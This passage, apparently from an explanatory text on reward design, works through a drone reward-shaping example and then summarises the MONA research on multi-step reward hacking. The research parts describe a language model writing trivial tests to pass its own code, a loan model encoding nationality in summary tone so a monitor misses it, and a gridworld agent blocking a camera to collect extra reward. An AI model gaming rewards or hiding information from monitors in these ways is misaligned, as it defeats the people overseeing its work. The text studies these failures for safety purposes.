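| Hover at the start for 200 steps | 0 − 20 − 0 | −20.0 |

This reward ranks the dash through the gap first and a crash above hovering, whereas most people would rank the detour first and the crash last. Increasing the weight on the danger term doesn't fix this, because any weight large enough to push the crash below hovering (above 41) would also push both flights through the gap below hovering.

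A better task reward depends only on outcomes. It gives 100 for arriving, −0.1 per step and −P for a crash, without discounting. If the drone never crashes, the detour now scores 87 and the gap 90, which is the right order. The right value of P depends on how much crash risk the owner would accept to save three seconds. If the owner would take the gap only when the chance of a crash there is below 1%, P should be 205. If the limit is one in 10,000, P should be about 30,000. A penalty that large is hard to train with, so this designer might do better with a cap on the crash rate or a learned safety check.

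A designer can also test whether the reward favors a risky flight through the gap over hovering. With P = 205, hovering for 200 steps loses 20 points, so flying through scores higher on average even if the drone crashes on more than a third of its trips. The indifference points in the driving survey exposed the same kind of flaw. To fix it, the designer can raise P or stop deducting points for time while the drone is parked.

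The progress and danger terms may still help the drone learn, and potential-based shaping would keep them from changing the best policy. Knox recommends plotting the true return and the shaped return separately during training. Suppose P is 30,000 and the drone learns to dash through the gap under the original shaping. The shaped return rises by 3.6 per trip, but if the dash adds one crash in a thousand trips, the true return falls by about 30. A designer who plots only the shaped return would see steady improvement. Keeping the two returns separate also lets each have its own discount factor.

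These checks take about an hour, but they can find errors only in the runs somebody thought to compare. The evidence for them is also limited, coming mainly from the driving survey and two very small studies of practitioners. Knox himself says the field has no established best practices yet.

### When a short horizon protects

A short horizon can also be a safeguard, because an agent that ignores distant rewards has no incentive to learn a long scheme for collecting them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built a training method on this idea. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent exploits its reward through at least two steps that don't work on their own.

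MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. If the approval equals the future return under the best possible policy, the agent learns that policy. If it equals the future return under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

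Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both in the first two.

In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even overly simple ones. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests. Both results held across ten training runs. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

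In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher because it learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, such as by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

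The third setting is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, where a camera detects it and ends the run. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step incurs a penalty of 0.01. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, pushing in the other, and then pushing in the first as well. The step penalty can't prevent this, because a run lasts at most 50 steps, so the penalties total at most 0.5, half the reward for the second box. Agents learned the trick under ordinary training but not under MONA. Training with MONA also made an agent that had already learned to cheat stop doing so, which shows that MONA does more than steer exploration away from the trick.

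Ordinary discounting could give some protection. Suppose the honest score takes 5 steps and the trick scores twice, after 15 and 20 steps. Ignoring the step cost, an agent prefers the honest score if γ is below about 0.945. But this protection depends on the timing, and a large enough reward for the trick would overcome it. Farquhar and colleagues prefer a hard cut-off, so that rewards beyond a fixed number of steps have no direct influence, however large they are. In the grid, longer cut-offs made the agent better at the task but also more likely to cheat.

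How well MONA works depends heavily on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality came back. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried approval from simple learned classifiers. In the original results, which Heath rechecked from the published data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA agent with ideal approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The best agent with learned approval didn't cheat either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so this agent may not have learned the task well enough to cheat. Most of Heath's experiments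 were also single runs.

Even with good approval, an agent trained this way won't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer can't recognise, such as the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. It can also still cheat in a single step, for example by writing code that returns the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for agents much more capable than those of early 2025, with plans that people can't evaluate. They did not recommend it for the early 2025 systems because they thought better monitoring would be enough.

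MONA also relies on the overseer to account for later harm. With γ at 0, a crash three seconds ahead has no direct effect on what a car learns. If the car needs 75 metres to stop, the overseer has to disapprove when it comes within 75 metres of an obstacle without braking. To do that, the overseer needs the same knowledge of stopping distances as someone designing a good danger penalty.
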